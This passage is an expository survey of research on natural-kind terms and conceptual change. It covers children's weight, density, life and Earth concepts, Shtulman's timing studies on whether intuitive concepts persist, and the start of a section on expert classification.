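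They think these results favour the view that words like "water" have two senses, one for appearance and use and another for underlying nature. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend a similar view in *Ambiguous Reference*. But some participants may have chosen the option with two senses only because they were unsure. Another group rated the two halves of that statement separately on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, and the averages were only 4.73 and 4.39. In an earlier experiment that Devitt and Porter describe, only 17% chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no".

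Later studies disagree. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 600 participants answered three types of question about newly discovered look-alikes. Their answers fit the view that only underlying nature counts, not the view that the words have two senses. Haukioja and colleagues, in *Reports from Twin Earth*, found instead that people consider both appearance and underlying nature, and that their judgements vary by degree with how similar the new sample is to familiar ones.

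In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2021) tested whether people think a word's reference can change with use. They told 200 English speakers about a group who arrive on Twin Earth in 1750, before anyone knows the composition of water. One of them, Mary, points to a pond and says there is water in it. Only about 15% of participants judged her statement true. In one version of the story, the group then drinks the liquid, bathes in it and calls it "water" for 40 years. In the other, they sleep for 40 years. In both versions, Mary then repeats her statement.

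Among participants who read that the group had used the word all that time, 32% changed their answer from false to true, compared with 2% of those who read that the group had slept. For "salt", in a second experiment with 200 people, the figures were 47% and 9%. So some people think a word can come to apply to something new through steady use, without anyone discovering or deciding anything. "Madagascar" seems to have changed this way, from naming part of the African mainland to naming the island. But 60% still judged Mary's later statement false. All the participants had also first passed a training exercise on telling truth from mere belief, so they may have been more careful than most speakers.

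Knowing the chemistry doesn't make people reserve the word "water" for H₂O. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, asked Italian chemists and laypeople to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contain. For liquids that people call water, the chemists' average estimate was 96% and the laypeople's was 69%. For similar liquids not called water, the averages were 68% and 51%, compared with a true figure of about 76%. Other chemists and laypeople rated how typical each kind of water was. Both groups' ratings closely followed how central that water is to human life, with correlations of 0.80 for chemists and 0.87 for laypeople. Adding the H₂O estimates improved predictions of typicality slightly for chemists and not significantly for laypeople.

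Devitt and Porter tried to avoid asking for intuitions by having people write their own statements about "catoblepas", an animal that medieval scholars described after misobserving wildebeest. They hoped to support the causal theory but found evidence for a descriptive theory too. They concluded that different natural-kind words probably work in different ways. They also concluded that unfamiliar words and fantastical stories make poor tests, because participants contradicted one another and themselves. These conclusions seem the safest reading of the other experiments too. Surveys can show how people use "water", but not whether dividing liquids by composition helps to explain how liquids behave.

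### Must two well-informed learners agree?

Suppose two learners know the mass, orbit and composition of every body in the solar system. They should agree about which bodies are round and which dominate their orbits. On the causal theory, if our samples and the relevant kind of similarity settle whether the word "planet", which they inherited from us, applies to Pluto, they must agree about that too. But the theory doesn't require either of them to reason with that category.

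On LaPorte's view, one learner could call Pluto a planet and another could refuse, and neither would be mistaken. Carnap's criteria would make agreement more likely if the learners had the same purposes, but the learners might still weigh simplicity or similarity to the old concept differently. Kuhn's account allows for a deeper difference, in which neither learner could add the other's categories to its own system. Even then, each could learn the other's system separately, as historians learn the vocabulary of phlogiston theory.

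If pluralists are right, the learners should agree about which groupings help to answer which questions, but they may ask different questions. Boyd's account adds a reason to expect some overlap, since any learner that wants to predict the same properties can use the causes that hold them together. *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism* (Conix and Chi, 2020) explains that the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall makes convergence part of the definition of natural kinds, which she takes to be the categories that would be useful to a wide range of actors. The paper also reports David Ludwig's point that this definition leaves out categories shaped by particular cultural practices. For example, a learner that never cooks may have little use for Dupré's category of onions.

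One of Magnus's arguments for the category "planet" suggests that computing power could matter as well. No general formula gives the motions of three bodies that attract one another, so astronomers rely on special cases, such as a planet so massive that they can ignore a nearby asteroid's pull on it. Magnus says such cases are useful to "computationally bounded agents". A learner that could calculate every body's path separately would not need this shortcut to predict orbits, though the category might still help it explain why so few large bodies share Jupiter's orbit.

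## How do children's concepts change as they learn science?

Many children learn to distinguish weight from density before age ten, much as Black distinguished heat from temperature. A large aluminium block can weigh more than a small steel one even though steel is denser, so someone with only one idea of heaviness will struggle to say which metal is heavier. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, looked for this confusion in 78 children aged three to nine.

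### Weight and density

Smith and colleagues first tested whether children had separate concepts of size and weight, and found that even the three-year-olds did. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had suggested that young children conflate the two, partly because some children thought popcorn gets heavier when it pops. Smith and colleagues asked children which blocks would fit into a box and which would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse. Some of the blocks were large and light or small and heavy, so a child who confused size with weight should have got these wrong. The children made only 11 mistakes in 624 judgements about the box. They made more mistakes about the bridge, but were wrong less often about the misleading blocks (10%) than about the others (14%).

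Density was much harder. The experimenters taught children to sort same-sized pieces of steel and aluminium into two "families". They then gave the children blocks of different sizes, one at a time, covered in yellow paper to hide the metal. The largest aluminium block weighed 300 g and the smallest steel one only 72 g, because the aluminium block was about twelve times as big. To sort the blocks correctly, a child had to judge how heavy each one was for its size. The small steel blocks and large aluminium ones accounted for 85% of the errors.

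In a second task, children held a steel block and a heavier aluminium block, one in each hand, and said which was steel. In a third, they looked at pairs of uncovered cylinders of wood, aluminium or brass and said whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". Smith and colleagues then classified each child by the answers to all three tasks:

| Age | Went by weight alone, or no clear pattern | Mixed weight with weight for size | Mainly went by density |
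|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 8–9 | 0% | 33% | 67% |

Smith and colleagues think the children in the middle column had a single concept that covered both weight and density. Ignorance of the word "density" can't explain their answers, because none of the tasks used it. These children also had some idea of an object being heavy for its size, or they would have gone by weight alone every time. They used this idea most when the task made it easy. They tended to sort a misleading block correctly if they had recently handled a similar-sized block of the other metal.

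Even when the experimenters asked only which of two cylinders was heavier, 11 children made mistakes that suggested they were thinking of density, such as choosing a smaller, denser cylinder that weighed less. Eight of the 11 had also mixed the two ideas in the density tasks, and seven of those eight had done a density task earlier in the same session. Thinking about heaviness for size seems to have affected how they judged weight. Two separate concepts that only shared a word should not have interfered with each other on such a simple question.

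Smith and colleagues explain the mixture of weight and density by noting that "heavy" always implies a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, and a suitcase can be heavy for a child to lift. Children treat "heavy for its size" as another such comparison until they have a reason to treat it as a different quantity.

A simpler explanation is that some of these children understood density but found it hard to allow for size. This probably accounts for some of the errors. Among the eight- and nine-year-olds, 75% had perfect scores when they could see the materials, but only 33% did when they had to choose between two covered blocks. Difficulty allowing for size doesn't explain why density affected judgements of weight, but only 11 children made that mistake, so the best evidence for a single concept comes from a small part of the sample.

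Smith and colleagues think that children separate density from weight as part of a wider change in how they think about matter, partly because of what children said in one set of interviews. Three-quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, often because it didn't feel as if it weighed anything. Three-quarters of the eight- and nine-year-olds said it weighs a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. Many of the children in between knew that a lump of clay was heavier than a lump of playdough the same size, but thought that very small pieces of the two would weigh the same. If weight is only what the hand feels, a crumb of clay has none, so it makes little sense to call clay itself a heavy material.

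They drew mostly on private schools and nurseries in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and compared different children at each age. The results therefore show a typical order of development but don't follow any one child through it. Many of the youngest children judged by weight and had no idea of density, so the order doesn't start with the undivided concept.

### Living things

As children grow up, they learn to distinguish weight from density and to group animals and plants together as living things. According to Carey, preschool children think of animals as beings that act and want things, much like people, and think of plants as more like rocks. They have no category of living things that includes both.

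Preschoolers' idea of "not alive" also differs from an adult's. When interviewers ask for examples of things that aren't alive, they name George Washington, a dead grandfather or monsters, but not tables and chairs. Carey's daughter, aged about three and a half, thought it was funny that statues weren't alive but she could still see them, when her grandfather was dead and she couldn't see him. She decided that her toy bear was "in between alive and dead".

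In the 1920s, Piaget found that young children often say the sun, the wind or a bicycle is alive. Two American psychologists repeated the study in 1940, asking whether each thing was "alive or dead". An adult would find this an odd question about a car, which was never alive. Yet the children gave much the same answers as children whom other researchers had asked whether a car was alive or not alive. This makes sense if the children didn't distinguish being dead from being inanimate.

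By about ten, many children think of the body as a sort of machine, in which the lungs take in air, the stomach takes in food, and the blood carries both around. They can then explain death as the machine breaking down. Plants also feed, grow, reproduce and die, so children can put them in the same category as animals. Children also come to separate "dead" from "inanimate", because a table was never alive and so can't die. Carey argues that because these changes depend on each other, a child's talk about life is locally incommensurable with an adult's, in Kuhn's sense.

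Some psychologists, including Frank Keil, disagree. They think preschoolers already have the basic categories of biology and only need to learn more facts. It is hard to tell who is right by watching most children, because those who know more facts about animals also tend to understand life and death better.

### Williams syndrome

Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, looked for people who had the facts without the theory. Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that usually causes mild to moderate intellectual disability but leaves people with a relatively large vocabulary. One 21-year-old woman with the syndrome had read several novels about vampires and could say that they climb into ladies' bedrooms at night and bite their necks. Asked why, she said she had never thought about it. After a long pause, she concluded, "Vampires must have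 an inordinate fondness for necks."

Johnson and Carey tested ten people with Williams syndrome, whose average age was 24 and who had the vocabulary of a typical 11-year-old. They compared this group with ten children who had similar vocabularies and were nearly ten years old on average, and with nine children of about six.

Johnson and Carey designed two sets of tasks to be as alike as possible, except that one required only knowledge about animals and the other required the concepts that Carey thinks preschoolers lack. In the first set, for example, they told participants that people have a thing called an omentum inside them and asked what else has one. In the second, they said that dogs have a golgi and asked whether people have one. Preschoolers treat people as the model for other animals and rarely reason from dogs to people, whereas adults count people as one kind of animal among many.

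| Task | Williams syndrome | Children with similar vocabulary | Six-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge about animals* | | | |
| Animals named | 14.4 | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| Said other animals share bodily properties such as breathing | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| *Concepts of life* | | | |
| Said correctly that an inanimate thing is not alive | 53% | 86% | 83% |
| Thought people share a dog's new property | 20% | 70% | 11% |
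| Results at the mature level, over all tasks in this set | 15% | 55% | 23% |

The people with Williams syndrome knew as much about animals as the children with similar vocabularies, but did worse on every measure in the second set. Most thought that surgery could turn a raccoon into a skunk. They described death as going away or as a kind of sleep, though half also mentioned that the body decays. None reached the mature level on more than two of the seven measures, while seven of the ten children with similar vocabularies reached it on at least three.

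Johnson and Carey concluded that learning facts is different from changing concepts. If the adult theory of life were only a larger stock of facts, people with equal knowledge should have done equally well on both sets of tasks. But Johnson and Carey conceded that they had tested only some of the relevant facts. They asked little about plants and nothing about what most organs do, although Carey and two other colleagues had found that young children who know what the organs do also tend to understand death better. People with Williams syndrome might also have trouble with causal explanations in general, including ones that need no new concepts. That could equally explain why the woman had never wondered why vampires bite people. Either way, many years of learning about animals had not given these ten people the usual adult theory of life.

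Most of the comparison children hadn't finished the change either. Earlier research had suggested that children acquire the mature theory by about seven or eight, but only two of these ten showed it consistently. Johnson and Carey suspect that the earlier age estimates were too low because children who take part in studies near universities tend to be advanced for their age.

### Models of the Earth

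Children see that the ground is flat and that things fall when nothing holds them up. Then adults tell them the Earth is a ball in space. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, interviewed 60 American children in the first, third and fifth grades and asked them to draw the Earth. They concluded that many had combined the two ideas into what they called synthetic models. In one, the Earth is a hollow ball and people live on flat ground inside it. In another, which Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022) call the dual Earth, people live on a flat Earth while a second, round one hangs in the sky.

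Vosniadou and Brewer classified 49 of the 60 children as each holding a single model of the Earth. According to *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat*, 12 believed in the hollow ball, eight in two Earths, one in a flat disc and one in a flat rectangle. That leaves 27 who believed in either a true sphere or a flattened one. In a follow-up, *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (1994), Vosniadou and Brewer found that most children also used a consistent model to explain why it gets dark at night.

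The physicist and education researcher Andrea diSessa doubts that early knowledge is organised like this, and thinks it consists of "a rather large number of fragments", each of which seems obvious in some situations. Two examples are that more effort gives a bigger result and that things have a stronger effect when they are closer. The second works well for fires and loud noises, but leads many people to say that summer is hot because the Earth is nearer the Sun. On this view, students of physics need to learn when each fragment applies and how to fit the useful ones together, rather than replace a wrong theory.

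A child with a flat-Earth theory should give the flat-Earth answer to every question, whereas a child with only fragments of knowledge might know that the Earth is round and still think people live only on top. Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, tested these predictions with 167 London children aged four to eight. Each child chose between a plastic ball, a ball with a flat top, and a disc, and then said whether a person could fall off the edge, whether people can live all over the world, and where the sky is.

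Nobes and colleagues calculated how often each combination of answers would occur if a child's answers had nothing to do with each other. Overall, 85% chose the ball, 66.7% said that people can't fall off, 71.3% said that people can live all over, and 53% put the sky all around. If the answers were independent, the share of children who got everything right would be

0.85 × 0.667 × 0.713 × 0.53 ≈ 0.21

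or 21%. The actual figure was 27%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Counting all the models that Vosniadou and Brewer had described, 36% of the children gave a matching set of answers, compared with 31% expected from independent answers and 82% in the American study. About 15 children chose the disc, but only one of them gave all the other answers that fit a flat Earth.

The calculation also shows why a few common patterns are weak evidence for models. The six most frequent combinations of answers covered 77% of the children, but independent answers would give almost exactly the same figure when most children get most questions right.

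Nobes and colleagues suggest several reasons why the American children looked more consistent. Young children find it hard to draw a ball with people all over it. Some of Vosniadou and Brewer's questions overlapped, since a child who says that the Earth has no edge is unlikely to say that people fall off it. Vosniadou and Brewer also adjusted their definitions of the models after seeing the answers, and allowed each child one answer that didn't fit. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2009), in *Mental models or methodological artefacts*, found that even adults gave some "naïve" responses to the test, which suggests that the test partly caused these responses.

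One weakness of the London method is that a child who has seen a globe may pick the ball because it looks familiar, without understanding how people can live underneath it. Drawing can't fully explain the hollow balls and flat discs, since other researchers still found them when children made or chose models. The London children also showed slight signs of consistency. Six who chose the disc gave identical answers to the other three questions, when only one or two would be expected to if answers were independent. The calculation that assumed independence fitted the youngest group least well.

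Most of the later evidence favours the view that children's ideas about the Earth's shape are fragmented. *Understanding the earth*, an overview from Nobes's side of the debate, lists studies in Australia, Britain, Estonia, France, the Netherlands and Sweden that used different methods from Vosniadou and Brewer's and questioned their conclusion. But the Earth's shape may be unusual, because children learn about it mainly from what people tell them. They lift things every day, so they could have a more coherent theory of weight than of the Earth.

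The results on weight don't settle whether children have theories or separate fragments of knowledge, because diSessa could describe "heavy" and "heavy for its size" as two fragments that different tasks bring to mind. Smith and colleagues' own explanation also depends on what each task brings to mind. Their case for a theory is stronger where ideas about weight and matter change together, but they acknowledge that these changes don't happen at exactly the same time in each child. Following the same children for several years would be a better test. If children have theories, learning that everything weighs something should soon change how they judge density, whereas fragments could change one at a time.

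### How could a child acquire a new concept?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people can't learn a new basic concept. On his account, they learn what a word means by guessing its meaning and testing the guess, but they can guess correctly only if they already have the concept.

Carey's answer is a process called bootstrapping. The learner first memorises a set of symbols and how they relate to one another, with little idea of what they stand for. These symbols are placeholders that the learner later fills with meaning, often by analogy. Carey's main example is counting. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four", but grab a handful when asked for three toys. Over the next year or so they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". They then notice that each next word in the list means one more object, and apply this to the rest of the list. Children can therefore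 learn the word "seven", and that it comes after "six", before they have the concept of seven.

The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues objected that this last step assumes too much. The pattern the child has noticed in the first few numbers would also fit a list that eventually started again from one, like the hours on a clock. Something else must lead children to the ordinary numbers, and bootstrapping doesn't explain what. Even if the objection is right, memorising symbols still gives children a structure to reason with before they fully understand it. A student can likewise learn that density is weight divided by volume, and only later work out what that means for a piece of steel.

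Chi argues that students often put a concept in the wrong ontological category, meaning that they mistake what basic sort of thing it is. Heat is a process, for example, but many students think of it as a substance. They also misunderstand diffusion. Ink spreads through water because its molecules move at random and more of them happen to leave the crowded part than enter it, but students tend to think the molecules are heading for the clear part. Chi calls diffusion an emergent process and argues that many students have no category for such processes. More examples of spreading ink won't help them much, because they will interpret each one in the same wrong way. They need to learn about emergent processes first and then move diffusion into that category.

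Chi's account plausibly explains diffusion, but not every conceptual change works this way. Black distinguished heat from temperature without knowing whether heat was a fluid or a form of motion. Weight and density are both properties of things, so separating them doesn't obviously move either into a new basic category. Chi's account fits plants better, since children who had grouped them with inert things come to see them as alive. But children must form the category of living things before they can move plants into it, and Carey's account covers that step more fully.

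### What helps children change their concepts

Smith and colleagues doubt that everyday experience is enough for children to separate weight from density. Most steel things that children pick up are heavy and most Styrofoam things are light, so children can rely on the rule that steel is heavy. More experience of the same kind would only strengthen the rule. Comparing a small steel block with a large aluminium one is a better test, but even after practice with such blocks, many children in the study still relied on weight.

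In the work on science teaching that Carey reviews, teachers also gave students new ways to reason about what they already knew. One method is to follow a belief to its limit. The teacher asks students to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then of one grain, then of half a grain, and so on. Most students agree that at some point the rice weighs nothing. The teacher then asks how a pile that weighs 2 grams can consist of pieces that weigh 0 grams. Students can see the problem without weighing anything, and the easiest way to resolve it is to accept that even the smallest piece has some weight.

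Another method uses drawings of boxes with dots in them. The number of boxes stands for volume, the total number of dots for weight, and the number of dots in each box for density. Suppose one drawing has six boxes with two dots each and another has two boxes with five dots each. The first has more dots in total, 12 against 10, but the second has more dots per box. The drawings separate weight from density for students who had a single idea of heaviness, so they can see at a glance how one object can be heavier while the other is made of a denser material.

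Carol Smith and three colleagues compared a curriculum built on such methods with a closely matched one that left them out, and Carey cites their 1997 results as evidence that the methods work. Both groups of students were taking science lessons, so extra teaching alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The results don't rule out that observations could be enough, since some eight- and nine-year-olds in the 1985 study already understood density and nobody recorded how they had learned it. A learner that could invent and compare many possible concepts might also need less help from a teacher. But it would still have to come up with a quantity like dots per box, because a longer list of which objects feel heavy doesn't contain one.

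## Does the old concept survive after the new one is learned?

Physicists gave up the single concept that had covered both heat and temperature, but people who learn a scientific theory may not give up their old concepts as completely. An adult who knows that all matter weighs something might still have the childhood idea that weight is what the hand feels, and overrule it. Psychologists look for these old concepts by timing people as they answer easy questions.

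### Timing true-or-false answers

The statements "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight" are both true, and anyone who has studied some physics should accept both. But a brick feels heavy and a bubble doesn't, so people who still have their childhood idea of weight would be inclined to answer "false" to the second. They should therefore be slower to answer about bubbles, even when they answer correctly, whereas people who have lost the idea should take about equally long over both statements.

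Researchers also include false statements, so that nobody can do well just by answering "true". Here is a full set for one predicate:

| | Intuition agrees with science | Intuition disagrees with science |
|---|---|---|
| True | Bricks occupy space | Air occupies space |
| False | Numbers occupy space | Rainbows occupy space |

Someone who still thinks of matter as whatever can be seen or felt should hesitate over both air and rainbows.

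In 2012 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel published a study that gave 150 college students 200 such statements, on ten subjects ranging from fractions to evolution. When intuition and science disagreed, the students were less accurate and took almost half a second longer on average, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* (Shtulman and Legare, 2020) puts the size of these effects at 0.91 for accuracy and 0.74 for speed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" people's first intuitions (quoted in Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction*).

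*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) describes an earlier version of the study with 65 students. Averaged over the ten subject areas, the students got 84% of the statements right when intuition agreed with science and 63% when it didn't. Their average response time was about 3.4 seconds when the two agreed and 3.8 seconds when they didn't.

The mistakes are weak evidence that an old concept survives, because a student who had never learned the science would make them too. In evolution and mechanics, the students did no better than chance when intuition and science disagreed. Response times are more informative, since researchers can discard the wrong answers. When Shtulman and Valcarcel discarded them, the delay remained statistically significant in nine of the ten subject areas. Some of the remaining answers must have been lucky guesses, so the best tests use facts that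 nearly everyone learns young, such as that plants are alive.

### Children, older adults and scientists

The delay appears in childhood. In *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, Young and Shtulman (2020) tested 142 children aged 5 to 12 on statements about life and matter. When intuition conflicted with science, the children were 18.5 percentage points less accurate and took 260 milliseconds longer to answer correctly.

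If old concepts faded with time or disuse, the delay should be smaller in people who left school decades ago, and smallest in working scientists. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the 200 statements to 104 students and 48 older adults, 21 of whom were professors:

| Group | People | Loss of accuracy when intuition disagrees | Delay |
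|---|---|---|---|
| Students, average age 20 | 104 | 18 points | 0.36 s |
| All older adults, average age 65 | 48 | 16 points | 0.69 s |
| Older adults who weren't professors | 27 | 20 points | 0.72 s |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 13 points | 0.82 s |
| Science professors | 10 | 9 points | 0.46 s |

The delay was nearly twice as long for the older adults as for the students. Older people answered everything more slowly, and statements about fractions accounted for almost 40% of the difference, so this doesn't show that old concepts get stronger. But the delay clearly hadn't gone away. The science professors had the shortest delay of the three older groups, though the differences weren't statistically significant. With only ten science professors, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction.

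Other researchers had already tested scientists. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill reported in 2009 that biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and two colleagues asked physical scientists to judge explanations under time pressure. The scientists tended to accept some explanations that give nature a purpose, such as "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion". Children freely explain nature this way, but educated adults mostly don't when they have time to think.

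Some of these scientists were answering questions outside their expertise. Shtulman and Young (2024) point out in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else, and a string theorist may rarely think about moss. The studies show that a scientific career doesn't remove every childhood intuition, but they are weaker evidence about concepts that a scientist uses every day.

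### Context and instruction

Shtulman and Young therefore tried to change the conflict. In their first experiment, 100 students judged statements about life and matter after seeing an image for two seconds before each one. One group saw scientific images, such as a diagram of the forces on an object before statements about weight. Another saw everyday photographs, such as dumbbells, and a third saw only a cross. The scientific images raised the odds of a correct answer to about 1.5 times those in the other groups, but didn't make students answer faster.

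Shtulman and Young think the diagrams brought the scientific sense of "weight" to mind. However, the images may just have made the students more careful, since they didn't help significantly more with the counterintuitive statements than with the easy ones. The delay was shortest among those who saw everyday photographs, at 103 milliseconds, compared with 140 for those who saw the cross.

In the second experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which explained the science and corrected common mistakes. They judged statements on both subjects before and after the tutorial. In the subject they had studied, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell about as much in the subject they hadn't studied, so practice with the task probably explains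 the drop. The children in Young and Shtulman's study also became more accurate after a short tutorial, but the teaching didn't affect their speed.

Shtulman and Young infer that teaching helps people choose the scientific answer but doesn't stop the intuitive one from coming to mind. Their results fit this explanation well, but seven minutes is very little compared with a lifetime of handling things that feel heavy or weightless, so the experiment can't rule out that enough practice would remove the delay.

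### Does a delay show that an old concept survives?

People could be slow to judge statements about bubbles for reasons unrelated to a childhood concept. For example, the sentences might be harder. The researchers controlled for this by using the same predicates in both kinds of statement and keeping the average length similar. They couldn't make the subjects of the sentences equally familiar, since people talk about fish more than coral, and they couldn't always make the reasoning equally easy. To see that 1/13 is greater than 1/30, a person has to remember that a larger denominator makes a smaller fraction. That step could take time even for someone with no mistaken theory of fractions, and fractions produced the longest delays at both ages.

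Familiar word pairs are another possible cause. Many people agree that cows drink milk, though adult cows drink water, presumably because they associate "cow" with "milk" and not because they have a theory of cows. They might likewise associate "alive" more with "tiger" than with "mushroom". Shtulman and Legare tested this by having 134 students each judge 400 statements about life and matter. They measured word association by searching a database of millions of published documents. "Alive" appeared in 1.4% of the documents that mentioned crocodiles and 0.5% of those that mentioned grass. To measure intuitive theories, they had the students rate whether each thing moves by itself, has goals and senses its surroundings, or, for statements about matter, whether people can see, feel and lift it.

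| | Variation in accuracy explained | Variation in speed explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of intuitive properties | 35% | 26% |
| Word association | 10% | 5% |

Controlling for one measure barely changed what the other explained, so familiar word pairs seem to account for only a small part of the effect. Shtulman and Legare acknowledge that the comparison favoured the ratings, because the ratings came from the same students whose answers were being predicted, while the documents came from many writers over many years. The word counts also did not reflect word order. But word association can't explain every delay. Shtulman and Young describe experiments in which adults saw two balls and judged which was more likely to float. The adults took longer to choose a large wooden ball over a small lead one than to choose between balls of equal size, as if the wooden ball's larger size still made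 it seem less likely to float.

A harder problem is that the ratings may not measure a separate theory. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is because penguins are unusual birds, not because a childhood theory left them out. Adults might likewise have only one concept of living things, the scientific one, with animals as its most typical examples. They would then be slow to accept grass as alive, because it is unlike an animal, and slow to reject fire, because it moves and grows. Shtulman and Legare's results fit this explanation about as well as their own. The single-concept explanation works less well for astronomy, where people are slower to agree that the Earth goes round the Sun than that the Moon goes round the Earth, although neither statement is about an unusual member of a category.

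Scientific American suggests a different explanation, that people may learn counterintuitive facts less thoroughly and so take longer to recall them. In the 2012 experiment, the students who answered most accurately overall were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements. This is some evidence against the explanation, but careful people tend to be both slower and more accurate. Shtulman and Legare also found a pattern more consistent with the explanation. Students who had taken more science and mathematics courses were slightly faster on counterintuitive statements and no faster on intuitive ones. The correlations were only about 0.2, so most of the differences between students remain unexplained.

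People might also hesitate because they have two senses of a word and wonder which one the question uses. "Air has weight" is true if weight is the pull of gravity on a mass, but false if it means heaviness in the hand. Shtulman and Legare reply that scientists and trained students still hesitate, although they should know that the question is about science. Even if the ambiguity does explain the hesitation, that would support the survival of the old concept, because people must have both senses to hesitate between them.

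However, people may retain something less than a theory. A fragment of the kind diSessa describes, such as "living things move", could slow someone down by itself. Shtulman and Harrington answer that the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every subject, and that scientists' beliefs are hardly incoherent. Neither point is decisive, since each concept could have its own fragment, and a scientist with a coherent theory could also retain some fragments. Shtulman and Lombrozo, in *Bundles of Contradiction*, concede that the timing evidence is indirect and that something smaller than a concept might persist.

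### Evidence from other methods

Some people with Alzheimer's disease state the old ideas. Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon found in 2008 that patients tended to define life by movement, and that many judged the Sun alive and plants not alive. Healthy people of the same age gave biological answers. A general decline in reasoning doesn't easily explain this difference, because the patients did normally on equally demanding questions about physics. In another study, patients were more willing than healthy older adults to accept the explanation that rain exists so that plants and animals have water.

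These results are hard to explain by familiar word pairs or difficult sentences, and they resemble young children's answers. They don't quite prove that the concept had persisted since childhood, because a patient who had lost their knowledge of biology could form it again by noticing, as a child does, that animals move and plants seem not to.

Brain imaging adds a little support. Kevin Dunbar and colleagues showed adults films of a large and a small ball falling, either together or with the large one ahead. Watching the films increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps detect errors and conflicts, even in people who correctly judged which films looked natural. Potvin (2017), in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, takes imaging and reaction times together as support for coexistence, and suggests that teachers should "stop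 the war on misconceptions". But activity in the anterior cingulate shows only that something conflicts, not whether it is a whole theory, a fragment or a habit.

Children can also have two useful ways of grouping the same thing. Young and Shtulman describe an experiment by Vosniadou and colleagues in which third- and fifth-graders could group water either with cola, lemonade and milk or with ice, vapour and snow. The children preferred to group it with the drinks, and took longer when they chose the other forms of H₂O. Both groupings are valid, so a child who learns some chemistry has no reason to stop grouping water with drinks.

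The evidence supports the conclusion that people who learn scientific categories mostly keep their older ones as well. It is strongest for life and matter, where people learn the science early and several methods give the same result. It is much weaker on whether the older categories still form a theory, and there is little evidence on how often they change what people do when they have time to think.

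### Why people keep both

Shtulman and Lombrozo consider several explanations. People might have only partly learned the new theory, but then it's surprising that experts show the conflict too. Old concepts might persist as useless remnants, though the brain tends to prune connections it doesn't use. Or they might belong to fast, automatic thinking that teaching doesn't affect. Shtulman and Lombrozo doubt this last explanation holds in general, because many intuitive theories resemble ones that Aristotle and other early scientists worked out by careful reasoning.

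They favour the idea that people keep old concepts because those concepts are still useful. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature, but many people think it works like a tap, so that turning it higher heats the room faster. This mistaken theory would mislead someone repairing the system, but it works well enough for someone who feels cold. Similarly, a physicist who knows that coats don't produce heat can still stay warm by choosing a "warm coat".

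This explanation is plausible, but the timing studies don't test it directly, since they measure how long people take, not how much they use each concept. Shtulman and Legare mention some suggestive evidence from language. English speakers know that the Earth turns and still say "sunrise", but they have stopped using "phlogiston" and "miasma", the bad air that doctors once blamed for disease. Shtulman and Legare think "sunrise" survived because people still picture the Sun as moving, while the other two words don't match any intuitive theory common today.

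## Do people who know more about living things sort them more alike?

People who learn a scientific category often keep the older one too, so learning more about nature needn't make them classify it alike. Psychologists and anthropologists have tested this by asking botanists, landscapers, fishermen and forest farmers to sort plants or animals they know far better than most people do. Comparing these experts is the nearest available test of whether knowledge makes categories converge, though they all have human senses and learn for human purposes.

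### How researchers measure agreement

A researcher writes the names of species on cards and asks each person to put together the ones that "go together by nature". The person then combines the piles into larger groups and splits them into smaller ones until no further grouping makes sense. The researcher uses the resulting hierarchy to work out how far apart the person places any two species. Suppose someone puts walleye and sauger in the same smallest group, then adds perch at the next level and bass at the one after. The walleye is then at distance 1 from the sauger, 2 from the perch and 3 from the bass.

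The researcher can compare these distances with distances in the scientific classification. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of distances rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation, because that share is the square of the correlation.

In consensus analysis, a researcher correlates each person's distances with everyone else's, checks whether one shared pattern explains most of the agreement, and scores each person on how closely they follow it. Two people who score 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they correlate at 0.70 instead, the shared pattern doesn't explain the extra 0.14. When members of a group regularly show this extra agreement with each other but not with outsiders, the group probably has its own way of sorting in addition to the common one.

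### Tree experts with different jobs

In 1997 the psychologist Douglas Medin and three colleagues published a study of how 24 tree experts around Chicago sorted 48 local trees. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes the experts as five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten park maintenance workers.

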